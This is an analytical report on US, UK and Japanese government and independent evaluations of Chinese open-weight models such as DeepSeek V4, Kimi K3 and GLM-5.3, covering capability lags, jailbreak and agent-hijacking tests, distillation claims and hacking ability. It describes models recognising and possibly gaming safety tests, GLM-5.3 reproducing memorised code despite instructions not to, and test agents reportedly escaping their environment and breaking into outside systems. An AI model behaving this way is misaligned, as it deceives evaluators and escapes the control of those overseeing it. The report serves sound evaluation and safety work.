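It is fairer to compare DeepSeek's models with other open-weight models. Hartford argued that open models generally have fewer safeguards than closed ones, and two tests partly support him. In Cisco's test from early 2025, Llama 3.1 405B failed almost as often as R1. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (July 2026) found that Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8 did better than two Chinese models and Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model from the American company Nvidia. Ubicloud, a cloud company, commissioned the study from the security firm Superagent.

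CAISI's results for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, count against Hartford, who called it "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but offered no figures. The model answered only a minority of the malicious requests under a jailbreak, while DeepSeek's models answered most of them. A developer can therefore release a model's weights and still train it to resist common jailbreaks. The difference was less clear on hijacking. CAISI reported that gpt-oss "matched or exceeded" the robustness of every DeepSeek model, a weaker result than the twelvefold lead of GPT-5 and Opus 4.

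Downloaded weights come without the outside filters that screen requests and answers in a hosted service, which complicates the comparison with closed models. In the safeguard tests for its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI left the American developers' filters on and added none to the Chinese models. It wanted to test each model in the form a customer would get, and it warned that tests through the Chinese companies' own services might give different results.

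That makes sense for a company deciding whether to run DeepSeek itself or pay for Claude. But the results reflect the filters as well as the models' training, and the company could add its own filters to DeepSeek. Hartford recommends a "guard model", a second model that checks inputs and outputs. CAISI did not test how much safer DeepSeek would be with one.

DeepSeek's own service does not seem to make up for the weak training. FAR.AI's researchers ran all their attacks on V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official interface, and nearly all worked.

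For serious misuse, DeepSeek and gpt-oss differ less than the jailbreak results suggest, because a determined abuser can remove the refusals from either model. DeepSeek's weak safeguards mainly help people who lack the skill or patience to do this.

### Hostile intent or low priority?

The results do not show that DeepSeek made its models insecure on purpose. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, blames a CCP drive to build competitive models as fast as possible and gain influence, which suggests neglect rather than sabotage. Hartford attributed the weakness to DeepSeek spending less on safety training than its American rivals. Neither gives figures for that spending.

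Neglect is a more likely explanation than sabotage. American models have failed similar tests, including Llama under Cisco's jailbreaks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet under NIST's hijacking attacks, and nobody suspects Meta or Anthropic of making them vulnerable on purpose. An agent that obeys any stranger's email also endangers Chinese companies as much as American ones.

Chinese researchers also found faults in DeepSeek's models. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tests R1 and V3 against the Chinese government's safety standard for generative AI and reports shortcomings in both. That standard isn't a neutral check on CAISI's work, since it counts some political speech as a safety problem. But a developer that wanted to harm only foreigners would have had good reason to meet it, so the shortcomings are some evidence that DeepSeek wasn't doing that.

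Ticong reported that Huawei and Zhejiang University later made a version of R1 with improved safeguards, called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei said blocked nearly all common threats. If that is right, R1's design did not make the original weakness unavoidable, and DeepSeek could have done more before release.

Lack of money can't be the whole explanation, though. R1-0528 was the most politically controlled model DeepSeek had released by then, yet it answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak. DeepSeek evidently had the skill and resources to train a model to avoid certain subjects. It put more effort into making the model avoid subjects that Chinese regulators care about than into making it refuse to help with hacking and fraud.

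## What have later government evaluations of Chinese models found?

Between December 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published evaluations of four more Chinese models, two from Moonshot AI and one each from DeepSeek and Z.ai. All four were behind the best American models, and in the spring of 2026 CAISI estimated the lag at about eight months. It found that DeepSeek's new model was cheaper than its closest American competitor on most tests. It also found that no public hijacking attack worked on Z.ai's model. During this period, CAISI stopped reporting on political slant and popularity and concentrated on hacking.

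### Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model, on 6 November 2025, and NIST published CAISI's evaluation on 12 December. CAISI considered it the most capable Chinese model at its release but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking was still behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 in programming and hacking.

Kimi's largest gains were in hacking and mathematics, although NIST wrote that the improvement was modest "in particular" in those two fields. On CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known software flaws, Kimi scored 50.5% to V3.1's 36.7%. It also had the highest score of all seven models on the SMT mathematics contest, 93.1%, although its lead over GPT-5 was worth less than one problem. The word "modest" fits some other scores better. Kimi tied V3.1 at 40.0% on Cybench's hacking competitions and was barely better at repairing software.

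Kimi also beat gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, on seven of the eight benchmarks.

CAISI expanded its test of political slant from English and Chinese to include Spanish and Arabic. When the questions were in Chinese, Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the listed Chinese Communist Party claims, about the same share as for DeepSeek's R1-0528. The share was 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. The slant was therefore not limited to DeepSeek, and testing only in English would have missed most of it.

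### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May. It used nine benchmarks in five fields. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved, and the last row is CAISI's estimate of each model's overall ability.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
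| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| FrontierScience (expert-level science) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics contest) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics contest) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics contest) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
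| Estimated ability | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

V4 was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. It beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests and on FrontierScience. But it was more than 30 points behind GPT-5.5 on the hacking exercises, PortBench and the abstract puzzles.

Two of those three tests are not public. CAISI built PortBench and keeps the tasks secret, and only a few outside parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it used, so a developer can't easily train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. That could be only part of the reason V4 did so much better on public tests such as SWE-bench Verified, because the hacking exercises come from a public collection and V4 did badly on those too.

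### How CAISI estimates capability lag

CAISI combined the benchmarks into one number using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Exam boards use it to work out each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of marks. CAISI treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions.

Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

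σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability, and that chance rises towards 100% on easier tasks and falls towards zero on harder ones. CAISI uses a program to find the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of many models (35 for the V4 evaluation, on 16 benchmarks). Each of the five fields gets equal weight, as does each benchmark within a field.

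CAISI then converts the abilities to a points scale, on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. The difficulty of the task cancels out when two models attempt the same one, so the difference in points is enough to compare them. For GPT-5.5 and V4 the calculation goes like this:

1. The difference in ability is 1260 − 800 = 460 points.
2. 460 / 400 = 1.15, and 10 to the power of 1.15 is about 14, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as good.
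3. Take a task that GPT-5.5 solves 80% of the time. Its odds are 80 to 20, or 4.
4. V4's odds are 4 / 14, or about 0.28, which is a success rate of about 22%.

On an easier task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, V4 would still succeed about 88% of the time. This is one reason the two models score so similarly on mathematics contests that both have nearly mastered.

GPT-5.5 made no mistakes on OTIS-AIME, so its odds there have no finite value. On the other eight benchmarks in the table, its lead in odds is much smaller than 14-fold. The largest is about fivefold, on the hacking exercises, where GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 scored 32%. Averaging over easy and hard tasks hides part of the gap. If GPT-5.5 solved half of a benchmark's tasks 99% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, it would average about 75%. V4, with odds 14 times lower on each task, would average 47%, and the odds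 calculated from these averages would differ only about threefold.

Finally, CAISI expressed V4's ability as a time lag by finding an American model that was about as capable. That model was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before V4. The lag therefore depends on when GPT-5 was released, not on how good GPT-5.5 is. A much better American model released tomorrow would put V4 further behind in ability but wouldn't change its lag at release.

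### How reliable is the figure of eight months?

CAISI gave its estimate of V4's ability a margin of error of 28 points either way but published no margin for the lag. The American frontier rose by about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 points a month. At that rate, an error of 28 points would change the lag by roughly half a month. The choice of benchmarks could change it much more.

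*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public tests. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Neither source compares Chinese models with American ones, though Chinese companies made many of the leading open models.

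Epoch AI describes the average gap in ability as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI likewise placed V4 roughly level with GPT-5 and the American frontier roughly level with GPT-5.5. The two therefore seem to disagree more about how to convert that gap into months than about how capable the models are.

CAISI's overall estimate also depends on how it weights each subject. Abstract reasoning counts for a fifth, and the only such test in CAISI's table is ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 did poorly. The three mathematics contests, on which V4 did very well, together count for another fifth. Equal weights are a reasonable default, but V4's lag would be hardly noticeable to a company that wanted a model for mathematics and much larger for one that wanted it for security work.

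Two weeks before the V4 evaluation, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argued in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) that treating the gap as a single distance hides which capabilities the models have. The formula has the same limitation because it gives each model a single ability score across all kinds of tasks. A single number describes V4 poorly because the model was level with Opus 4.6 in mathematics but far behind it in hacking.

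CAISI responded to the suspicion that it had picked tests on which V4 did badly by stating that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and had not chosen them for their results. The inclusion of at least four of the nine in its 2025 evaluation supports this, but outsiders have only CAISI's word that the newer tests were also chosen in advance. Committing to the list beforehand rules out choosing tests after seeing V4's scores, but it doesn't show that the tests fairly represent what people use AI for.

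CAISI also contrasted its result with DeepSeek's own figures, which it read as placing V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, models about two months old. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek's paper compared V4's reasoning and agent abilities to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and said V4 trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". The disagreement was therefore between DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months and CAISI's estimate of eight.

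Brand and Lambert (2026) summarised CAISI's chart as showing a growing gap in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*. CAISI itself wrote only that the American frontier tended to lead by roughly eight months. Its next report pointed to a shorter lag, though it used different benchmarks.

### V4's lower costs

In 2025, CAISI found that V3.1 was more expensive to use than GPT-5-mini. It later found that V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model left after excluding those that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token.

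The token prices help explain this. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million new input tokens, more than twice OpenAI's $0.75. But for text the model had recently read, it charged about 1.5 cents per million tokens, against OpenAI's 7.5 cents. Agents reread so much text that this discount can outweigh the higher price of new text. V4's output was also cheaper, at $3.48 per million tokens against $4.50.

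CAISI counted only the tasks that both models solved, which leaves out money spent on failures. It also left out PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 for technical reasons. Neither choice is likely to have affected the main result much, because the two models were about equally capable.

The savings over larger American models are far greater. AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro at advertised prices, although Opus got further.

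### GLM-5.2

Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), which Tsinghua University researchers founded in Beijing in 2019, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of the model on 8 July and published it on 17 July. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and that it was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

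| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on browser software) | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

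GLM-5.2's six-month lag, compared with V4's eight, doesn't show that Chinese developers were catching up, because much of the apparent progress may come from a change of tests. The two models scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks used for both, and GLM-5.2 had a clear lead only on the hacking exercises. Yet CAISI matched V4 with GPT-5, from August 2025, and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, from December. Between the two evaluations, it dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's worst tests, and added ExploitBench.

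CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable at hacking as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In separate tests, AISI found a gap of four to seven months.

CAISI took some care to show GLM-5.2 at its best. It used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics contests, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. It also gave all the models the same budget of weighted tokens on most of the agent tests. A token the model writes counts in full, one it reads for the first time counts as a quarter, and each rereading adds 2%, so an agent can often reread its own history without using much of its budget.

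The American models took the capability tests without their outside filters, which CAISI left on for the security and safeguard tests.

GLM-5.2's best result was against agent hijacking. CAISI hid instructions for four kinds of malicious task in the emails, calendar entries and documents of a simulated office. It tried 31 publicly known attacks on each model in practice scenarios, chose the most effective one for each task and hiding place, and used it in new scenarios. None of these attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI ran the downloaded weights with no added filters, so the resistance came from the model itself, and a company running GLM-5.2 on its own computers would have it too.

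In a harder test, a program repeatedly generated new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. CAISI ran this test on only one malicious task, with the instructions hidden in one kind of place, so the ranking is less certain than the result for public attacks.

The results for misuse were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused to build working attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks, which state no malicious purpose. Its refusals therefore seem to depend more on how someone describes a task than on what the task is. Security researchers also build such attacks to test their own systems, so a developer that blocked all of this work would lose legitimate users.

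GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. CAISI described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals.

### Kimi K3

CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Moonshot had opened the model to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. This time, the institutes released their results before the weights were due, on 23 July.

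The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did not reach the highest level, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the most capable American models reached it in 20 on average.

In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached on average step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

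The American models ran with their system-level safeguards off, so the scores compare the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is less certain than those for the other models, because the institutes based it on ExploitBench alone.

GLM-5.2's score of 24% is slightly higher than the 21.4% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier. The difference is too small to change the ranking, but it shows that scores on the same benchmark can shift between evaluations.

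### Evaluations since September 2026

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI published an assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on 17 September. In early December, it was still the newest assessment of a Chinese model on NIST's list. Chinese companies had newer models by then. The newsletter Interconnects had discussed Kimi K3.1 Pro and a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October.

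Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested GLM-5.3, but its first attempt went badly wrong. The model scored 0.61 out of 16 on ExploitBench, well below the older GLM-5.2. The news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) explains that GLM-5.3 had not submitted any work for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. The score rose to 8.34 after the institute changed three settings, which mainly affected how its software returned the model's earlier reasoning to it.

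CAISI checks for such faults by reproducing some of the developer's published results. It reproduced V4's result on GPQA-Diamond, and GLM-5.2's results on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics contest. Both tests only require the model to answer questions, so they could miss a fault that appears only when a model works as an agent over many steps.

### What CAISI stopped reporting

The first DeepSeek evaluation covered everything from hacking to download counts. Later ones were narrower.

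| Evaluation | Capability | Cost | Hijacking and safeguards | Political slant | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 to V3.1, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Hacking only | No | Whether it refused hacking tasks | No | No |

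The most surprising omission is political slant, the one subject on which the Action Plan mentioned publishing results. CAISI may have continued the tests without publishing them, but its three evaluations from May to July 2026 include no results on slant and no explanation for the omission. A government office choosing a model can't tell from CAISI's work whether V4 or GLM-5.2 has the same slant as earlier Chinese models.

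CAISI's reports stopped covering adoption at the same time, although Lutnick had included it in CAISI's list of duties. The GLM-5.2 report gives Z.ai's 2025 revenue ($105 million) and market value ($65 billion), but not how many people use its models.

One likely reason for the change is that AI models had become much better at hacking. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps it had ever seen, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A small centre would have had good reason to have its staff work out when a model that anyone can download would catch up.

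The change makes the later work more useful for safety, because a downloadable hacking tool has much more serious consequences than a popular chatbot. But it also makes progress harder to follow, since no two of the five evaluations cover the same subjects. For example, the improvement in resistance to hijacking between DeepSeek's 2025 models and GLM-5.2 is measured across different companies' models and different tests.

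### Do the models know that they are being tested?

Models sometimes detect that a situation is artificial and behave differently as a result, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Until recently this was mainly a problem with American models. According to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), the research lab Neo Research reported in June 2026 that Chinese models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could also tell when they were being evaluated.

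Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that the Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months. In one case, V4 Pro's reasoning included a remark that the scenario was probably fictional.

This matters most for tests of behaviour. A model that recognises a fake office might ignore planted instructions that it would follow in a real one, or refuse a request that it would otherwise answer. CAISI's hijacking test uses a fake office, and keeping the scenarios secret doesn't help if the model can tell that the emails are invented. GLM-5.2 may therefore have resisted every public attack partly because it recognised the test. Neo Research's findings about Kimi and DeepSeek don't show that GLM-5.2 did so, and CAISI's report describes no check for it.

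Capability scores are more reliable, because a model can't solve a hard problem just by noticing that it is being tested. It could do worse on purpose, but nothing in these evaluations suggests that Chinese models did.

Test awareness also complicates comparisons between countries. If American models recognised CAISI's tests in 2025 and Chinese ones did not, some of the large American lead in security that year may have come from models behaving better when they recognised a test. As Chinese models become equally good at spotting tests, their scores could approach the American ones without any improvement in how they behave with real users. Testers could check for this effect by varying how realistic a scenario is and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

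## Do independent tests support the developers' warnings of 2026?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic warned that Chinese companies were copying American models by training on their answers. They also warned that Chinese open-weight models were becoming powerful hacking tools with little protection against misuse. Outsiders have been able to check very little of the first warning. The second is much better supported, because government institutes and independent researchers have tested the same models and mostly agree that they are only months behind American ones at hacking.

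### What OpenAI and Anthropic said about copying

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. The dispute is over doing this with a competitor's model, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service forbid. Distillation itself is not controversial, and DeepSeek openly used it on its own work when it trained R1's smaller versions on about 800,000 examples.

In a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI repeated its earlier accusation against DeepSeek. It said people linked to DeepSeek were disguising where their requests came from to get around OpenAI's restrictions, but it did not publish the number of requests.

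On 23 February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and the Shanghai developer MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Thirteen million exchanges could supply many times the number of examples that DeepSeek used for R1's smaller versions. Anthropic traced 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than a fifth of the number of examples used for those versions. These exchanges could have helped DeepSeek teach a model particular skills, but they could hardly account for its models' overall abilities.

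None of the three companies immediately answered reporters' questions about the figures. DeepSeek gave its fullest public reply earlier, about OpenAI, when *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025. DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned to reason by copying OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that R1's base model was trained on web pages, some of which contained text generated by OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the paper, could not rule out copying, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1 suggested that DeepSeek's method worked without it.

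### What outsiders could check

Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and information from other firms. Outsiders don't have those records, and even complete records wouldn't show what a company did with Claude's answers. Developers also question rivals' models to test them, as Anthropic did with R1, though that seems unlikely to require 13 million exchanges.

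Testers can also look for signs of distillation in the finished model. Graphistry, a data analysis company, suspected that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not comment. Similar answers from two models are weak evidence of deliberate copying, because every developer trains on the web, which is full of text from American models.

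In July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best answers of Anthropic's Claude Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that the government tests of Kimi K3 fit this accusation. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about offensive hacking, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have seen few examples of that skill.

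But the same pattern could easily arise without copying. Hacking was also DeepSeek V3.1's weakest area in 2025, and long tasks with many steps are hard for most models that trail the leading ones. Neither government institute reported testing for distillation in its work on Kimi K3, which covered only hacking, and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 did not include such a test either. The government has repeated the companies' accusation but has not published independent confirmation.

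### Why the companies call copying a safety problem

The commercial complaint is that a competitor that trains on Claude's answers gets some of the benefit of research and computing that Anthropic paid for, while paying only for the requests. Critics see some irony in this, since OpenAI asked the government in 2025 for permission to train on other people's copyrighted work.

Anthropic also argued that copies are dangerous because they may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. Someone copying Claude can keep its useful answers and discard its refusals, and the copy doesn't include the filters around Claude. If they publish the copy's weights, nobody can withdraw them.

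This is plausible, but a developer that trains a model without copying can leave out safeguards just as easily. Distillation matters for safety mainly if it lets a careless developer build a dangerously capable model sooner. How much sooner is unknown. Anthropic also had a policy interest in the answer, because it argued that Chinese progress depended partly on copying American models and so did not prove that chip export controls had failed.

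Z.ai's next model is evidence that blocking distillation would not be enough. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by giving GLM-5.2 more training in simulated workspaces, including some that rewarded it for finding security flaws. Its score for building attacks more than doubled, a larger gain than Z.ai had aimed for. This kind of training doesn't require any answers from Claude, although Z.ai has not disclosed all its training data.

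### The warnings about GLM-5.3

The first public warning about GLM-5.3 came from its developer, Z.ai. When it introduced the model on 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports.

Three days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, posted a link to Z.ai's launch page and wrote that open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the level of the best models would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". This was a prediction about attackers, and Z.ai's own scores were the main public evidence about the model at that point.

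| Z.ai's results | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on browser software) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, attacks built in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, attacks built in six hours | 130 | 247 |

Baptista and Chen explained for Reuters that Mythos 5 is a version of Claude Fable 5 without the safeguards against hacking, and that Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has vetted. GLM-5.3 was level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws, so "at or near the best" was a fair description of that skill, but it was far behind at turning flaws into attacks. With four more hours, GLM-5.3 completed 25 more tasks, while Mythos 5 completed 66 more.

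OpenAI sells access to closed models and stands to gain if customers or governments come to distrust open ones. It also gave this warning at an awkward time, a few weeks after agents it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

Anthropic's warning came with test results from Fasano and colleagues at the company, who reported on 29 September that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks without human help. It did so in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), a Reuters report. The team also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

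This comparison used Mythos Preview, from April 2026, not the stronger Mythos 5. The title of Abdullahi (2026), *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, makes this clear, but the title of Ahmed (2026), *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, does not. A reader of the second title could easily think GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best American models of September.

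### Did others find the same hacking ability?

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September, twelve days before Anthropic's. It found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and about four months behind the leading American systems. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, four months before GLM-5.3's launch, so the government and the company roughly agree.

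Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. Its corrected score comes to 52%, close to Z.ai's own 54.4%. CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview in July. The testers used different software, so small differences mean little, but three organisations with different interests got compatible results.

Estimates of the lag vary more.

| Tester, 2026 | Open-weight model | Comparison | Lag |
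|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 on short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, September | GLM-5.3 | Leading American systems | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models at earlier dates | 6–7 months |

AISI got its two figures from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and every model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched American models that were four months older at every level of difficulty, from novice to expert. The longer lag came from simulated company networks like the one in the Kimi K3 tests. AISI considered this weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model that got stuck might have lacked either hacking skill or long-term planning.

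AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months during most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by July. Its setup probably made the open models look slightly worse than they were, because AISI did not tune its methods to get the best performance from them.

Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index that Epoch AI built from hacking benchmarks to find when closed models had reached GLM-5.3's score. Six or seven months before August was January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought a jump in hacking ability in April. The difference between CAISI's estimate of four months and Epoch's of six or seven therefore matters more than its size suggests, because CAISI's estimate places GLM-5.3 around that jump and Epoch's places it before.

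Epoch and CAISI also disagree about whether open models are further behind in hacking than they are overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months across all subjects and a longer lag in hacking. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which was six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. Different benchmarks could produce this disagreement even if neither group made a mistake.

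Irregular, a security company that has also tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks that drew on real incidents. The model completed 3 of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in an earlier assessment, although the scenarios were not identical. Counting every attack completed at least once is a generous way to score, since it doesn't show how reliably an attacker could succeed with the model.

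In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and had GLM-5.3 look for them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that code memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model can find a planted flaw by comparing the code with a memorized original, without identifying why the change is dangerous. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular instructed it not to.

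Remembered code could also affect results on CyberGym, where GLM-5.3 got its best score, because that benchmark consists of known flaws. But Irregular had seen American models use remembered code too, so memory doesn't necessarily explain why GLM-5.3 did as well as those models.

Later testing weakened some of the reassurance from the summer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 had built no complete attacks on ExploitBench in July. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reported that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held, but that much more hacking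 ability was now available to anyone who could download a model.

### How much does the safeguard finding matter?

The most striking finding about GLM-5.3, the figure of 64% to 100%, comes from Anthropic, a competitor. Fasano and colleagues added that the same techniques never succeeded against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, since the company presents Claude as the responsible choice and GLM-5.3 costs much less to use. Anthropic also knows its own defences best, so its tests may have favoured them unintentionally.

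Anthropic competes with the developer of GLM-5.3, but its finding is unusually easy to check because anyone can download the model and test it. Irregular tested the official weights, and the model refused none of the 13 attack scenarios. FAR.AI, which doesn't sell a rival model, had earlier reported in *Security Stress Test* that it nearly always got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's safeguards. These results make Anthropic's finding believable, although neither reproduces its percentages.

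The published government evidence on this point is less direct. CAISI's September findings confirmed how capable GLM-5.3 was, but not how often its safeguards failed. CAISI's July results for GLM-5.2 were mixed, though that model refused most openly malicious hacking requests. Anthropic may have found weaker safeguards in GLM-5.3 because it used different techniques or longer tasks, or because the extra security training had made the model more likely to help.

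Z.ai had announced protections for GLM-5.3 that included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Only the training comes with the downloaded weights, so comparing the downloaded model with Claude and all its filters doesn't show which company is better at training a model to refuse.

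The exact bypass rate matters mainly for people who lack the skill to remove the refusals from GLM-5.3's weights. The larger danger is that the model is capable and its weights are public. Government testers had established its capability before Anthropic published.

### Z.ai's delay and the case for defenders

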